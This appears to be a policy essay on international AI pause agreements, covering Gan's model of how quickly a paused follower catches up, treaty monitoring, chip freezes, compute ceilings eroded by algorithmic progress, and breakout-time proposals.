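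In February, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In mid-August, the company insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it said that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

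These pauses show that a company can stop part of its training and restart it within weeks. They are weak evidence about a pause under a treaty, because each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and didn't have to convince rivals that it had stopped. After a pause of several years, a company might have lost researchers or committed its chips to customers, so restarting could take longer.

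*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until the 23rd. This delay hardly matters for a company's own safety measures, but under a treaty, a rival that relied on such announcements would have lost three weeks of its time to respond.

### How long a leader could stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a paused country would have to respond if its rival restarted in secret. It is a working paper from November 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it.

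Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up methods from the leader. Let *a* be the speed of its own research, *G* the gap in capability, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the follower catches up after

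T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs longer to catch up than the number of months it was behind.

For example, suppose the follower is 100 points and six months behind the leader, so it gains about 16.6 points a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. In the first six months after the leader stops, the follower closes 69 points of the gap. By then diffusion adds only about 4 points a month, so the last 31 points take another six months, and catching up takes about 12 months in all.

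The doubling, however, is an assumption. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and calculated how much diffusion they imply. In his full model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, a six-month lead would last only about six months.

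### Why the time shrinks during a pause

If both countries now agree to pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. He also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two.

With these speeds, the simple formula gives a catch-up time that falls from 12 months to about 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's full model, in which more capable AI models also speed up research, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. A government that looked only at the two countries' best AI models would see no change, even though after two years it had lost about half its time to respond.

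Inspectors would also have to detect secret programmes faster as the pause goes on. If they needed ten months to discover one run by the follower, they would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year into it the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors found the programme.

### The critical window

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. He gives each possible outcome a payoff:

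| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Two countries deciding whether to pause AI development face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if they pause together than if they race, but each would gain most by advancing while the other pauses. If one breaks the pause and monitoring exposes it in time, the other restarts too, and both receive the racing payoff of 1.0.

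Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that the breakout stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−mw). A country has no reason to break out if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

The left side is the payoff from complying and the right side is the expected payoff from breaking out. The condition holds when *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

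Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A country will join only if pausing still pays at least as much as racing, so 2.5 − 27*m* must be at least 1.0. This limits *m* to 0.0556. At that level of monitoring, the window must be at least

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
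|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race. Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that an agreement is possible. Racing remains a stable outcome because neither country wants to pause alone.

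At the start, monitoring also needs to catch only 32% of breakouts within the window to deter them, because the risk of a race is enough to make breaking out unattractive. The other 68% of attempts would succeed. Governments that fear a decisive defeat might well demand a 90% detection rate, which would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even on the first day.

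### How the date changes

Gan reports how long an agreement could last under other assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verify that they do the same safety research | 25.5 |
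| The follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the pause. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and after 31.8 months a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

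Equal rivals have a harder problem because neither has a lead to protect it. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin an agreement.

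In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed, as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. In the Plan A story, China starts with a tenth of the American computing power. If Chinese researchers used each chip as well as Americans do, their own research would run at about 0.32 of the American speed. Gan's results put the last possible month at 8.0 for a follower at 0.27 and 2.5 for one at 0.42. On this rough reading, an agreement between the United States and China would last well under a year without cheaper monitoring.

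### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and he calls the calibration illustrative. His dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

When he replaced the game's mild risks with those in his own simulated scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting rather than join the race, so its threat to restart was not credible. An agreement became possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a lower risk of catastrophe, the countries had less to gain from a pause, and an agreement was possible for only the first few days.

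Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader's paused models is enough to gain an advantage. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes them, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breakout therefore fails if all that matters is reaching that level first, though a temporary lead might be decisive if a country could use it for a military or cyber attack.

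The assumption that the follower secretly runs its whole normal research programme probably makes the window too short. Inspectors who had found most of the country's chips would notice a programme that large, and a hidden one using a few percent of the chips would take longer. However, Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring. He leaves out the danger that inspections help an enemy, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise and which could make even cheap monitoring unacceptable.

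The mechanism seems more reliable to me than the dates. A country that can use more computing power each month can catch up faster from the same starting point, whatever payoffs one assumes.

### Freezing chips as well

In Gan's equations, the date of a breakout matters only because the follower's research capacity has grown in the meantime, so stopping that growth could be a remedy. A secret programme that began in month 24 would then have the same models and resources as one that began in month 1, and would take just as long. The window would stop shrinking, and the limit of 18.9 months would disappear.

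This conclusion follows from Gan's proof, which requires capacity to grow, though he does not draw it himself. He does show that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months.

The chip freeze would have to cover both countries, since the leader could break out of the pause too. Its main drawback is that the current chips would limit how much people could use existing models, although engineers could still make those models more efficient. Chips are also only part of research capacity, because better algorithms can do more with the same chips.

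### What a fixed compute limit is worth after two years

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a given capability needs each year. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

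| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Ceiling that would keep capability the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 10²² |

Algorithmic progress would also let hidden chips train capable models faster. The draft allows 16 H100s outside declared sites, and at first these would need two years to reach the ceiling. After two years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, they could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. At 6× a year, they would need 20 days.

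Estimates of how fast AI models become more compute-efficient vary widely. An analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves a model when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate was that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 6 each year. Using each family alone gave estimates of 4×, 5× and 20×, so the result depends heavily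 on which models are used.

Some newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses about 10× a year but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers can match a level that someone else has already reached. It estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023–25, depending on the method, and projects about 20× for the following year.

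| Source | Central estimate per year | Range per year | Central estimate over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–23 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 7× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None given | 2–6× | 4–36× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 36× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 100× |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 400× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements. Even so, a negotiator could not tell from these figures whether a fixed ceiling would lose most of its value in two years or hardly any of it.

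### Would algorithms keep improving under a limit?

Algorithms may not keep improving at past rates during a pause, because those rates come from years when companies were also greatly increasing their compute. Some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better algorithms may have made small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, while an earlier estimate for language models in general was 22,000 times. Most of the measured gain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

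If this is right, part of the apparent progress came from using the same few ideas on a larger scale, and a ceiling on compute would hold back that part. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for much larger runs are extrapolations. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also high enough for many improvements to work well.

Researchers may need large computers to discover good methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. If this remains true, a small hidden team would struggle to make such advances, though it could still copy published methods.

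The draft treaty's ban on such research should also slow progress if people obey it. A pause that allowed this research would slow progress less, so 3× or 6× a year seems more plausible in that case.

Epoch AI points out that much recent progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers can use a strong model to produce data for training a weaker one, a technique called *distillation*. In an early example, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. During a pause, a secret programme could distil any powerful model that people were still allowed to use. Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps a leader advance, because the stronger model has to exist first.

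Better algorithms would weaken a freeze on chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. If a freeze stopped that growth but algorithms improved by 3× a year, a secret programme's effective computing power would still double every seven and a half months, assuming better algorithms helped it as much as extra chips would. At 6× a year, it would double in less than five months, faster than Gan assumes for chips. Freezing chips would still slow the follower down, but the window would keep shrinking unless algorithms stopped improving too, which inspectors can hardly check.

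### Chips as dry tinder

Some researchers worry that AI development could surge if a pause ended suddenly. Factories may keep making chips while companies are not training better models, so the stock of chips would grow. If the agreement then collapsed, each country could immediately train much larger models. A longer pause would let more chips accumulate, so the new race might be faster.

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the available compute kept growing at that rate through a two-year pause, the first large run afterwards could use 25 times as much as the last run before it. If algorithms also became nine times as efficient, the effective compute would be 225 times as great. Companies normally make such an increase gradually and test several models along the way, but if the pause collapsed,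 they would have a strong incentive to make the whole increase in a single run.

This calculation probably overstates the danger. Part of the fivefold growth came from companies putting a larger share of their chips into a single run. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. Gan's model does not account for this either, because it treats the growth in computing power as given. But demand for existing models could still justify many new data centres, and a government that expected the pause to fail might pay for chips itself.

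Plan A nevertheless calls for the number of chips to grow. With more computing power, developers could use training methods that are safer but less efficient. Governments can also guard chips more easily than algorithms, which leak. So if models are to improve at all during the agreement, Plan A favors improving them with more chips rather than better algorithms.

One plan to limit the danger of a later race would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country's chips would be close to its rival and hard to defend. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them, and both would fall back on smaller agreed reserves. One contributor to the plan estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or badly deteriorate within ten years.

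Under this arrangement, the two governments would have to place enormously valuable equipment where a rival could threaten it, and each would have to believe that the other would destroy its share in a crisis. A government might hesitate in the hope of saving its chips, or try to seize the other's before the destruction began. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree. Davidson's alternative of not building the extra chips avoids these problems, but it gives up the additional computing power for safer methods and restricts the use of existing models.

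### Setting the limit by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal, written shortly before Trump and Xi met, would base the permitted level of AI on how long a breakout would take. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Similarly, governments would choose a level of AI from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system. Under the proposal, a system is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks.

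The level is chosen this way because existing models speed up the development of their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system may therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model that is safe in itself could leave other countries too little time to stop someone who used it to build the next one.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or allowing each organisation fewer chips. They would also adjust the rules as things changed. For example, if someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the authorities might order companies to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one.

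The author believes that, at current rates, fully automated self-improvement is one to two years away, so a freeze at today's level would leave less time than the target. The proposal therefore calls on companies to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6, the model family that includes Astra, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Unlike the AI proposals discussed earlier, this one combines a freeze with a reduction.

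Aiming for a response time is better than setting a fixed compute threshold because it accounts for better algorithms and growing chip stocks. But it requires an estimate of the breakout time, which is much harder to make for AI than for uranium. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP and a hidden site has 10,000 H100s working at the efficiency assumed earlier.

| Compute the dangerous model needs | Time with current algorithms | Time with algorithms nine times as efficient |
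|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 4 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 32 years | 3.6 years |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right for AI, whereas engineers know how much enrichment a bomb requires. An error by a factor of ten could turn a three-year warning into four months. The proposal acknowledges this uncertainty and aims for three years partly so that the true figure will be at least one. The table suggests this margin may be too small.

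Deleting models would also delay a restart less than it seems. A company could keep a secret copy, and inspectors could hardly prove that none existed. Even if every copy were deleted, the staff would still know how they had built the model, and they would have the chips and probably the data to rebuild it. Anyone could also start from models that companies have released for download, which the author thinks are only six to eight months behind the best ones.

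Deleting the strongest AI models would still slow a restart somewhat, because developers would lose their best tools for automating AI research and rivals could no longer distil from them. Whether a few months' delay is worth the loss to everyone who uses those models depends on how close a dangerous system is, which is uncertain.

The three models named for deletion all belong to American companies. In 1921, Hughes offered to give up American ships only in exchange for cuts by Britain and Japan. If China had no comparable model to delete, an American government would probably want something else in return, such as Chinese limits on chips or early access for inspectors.
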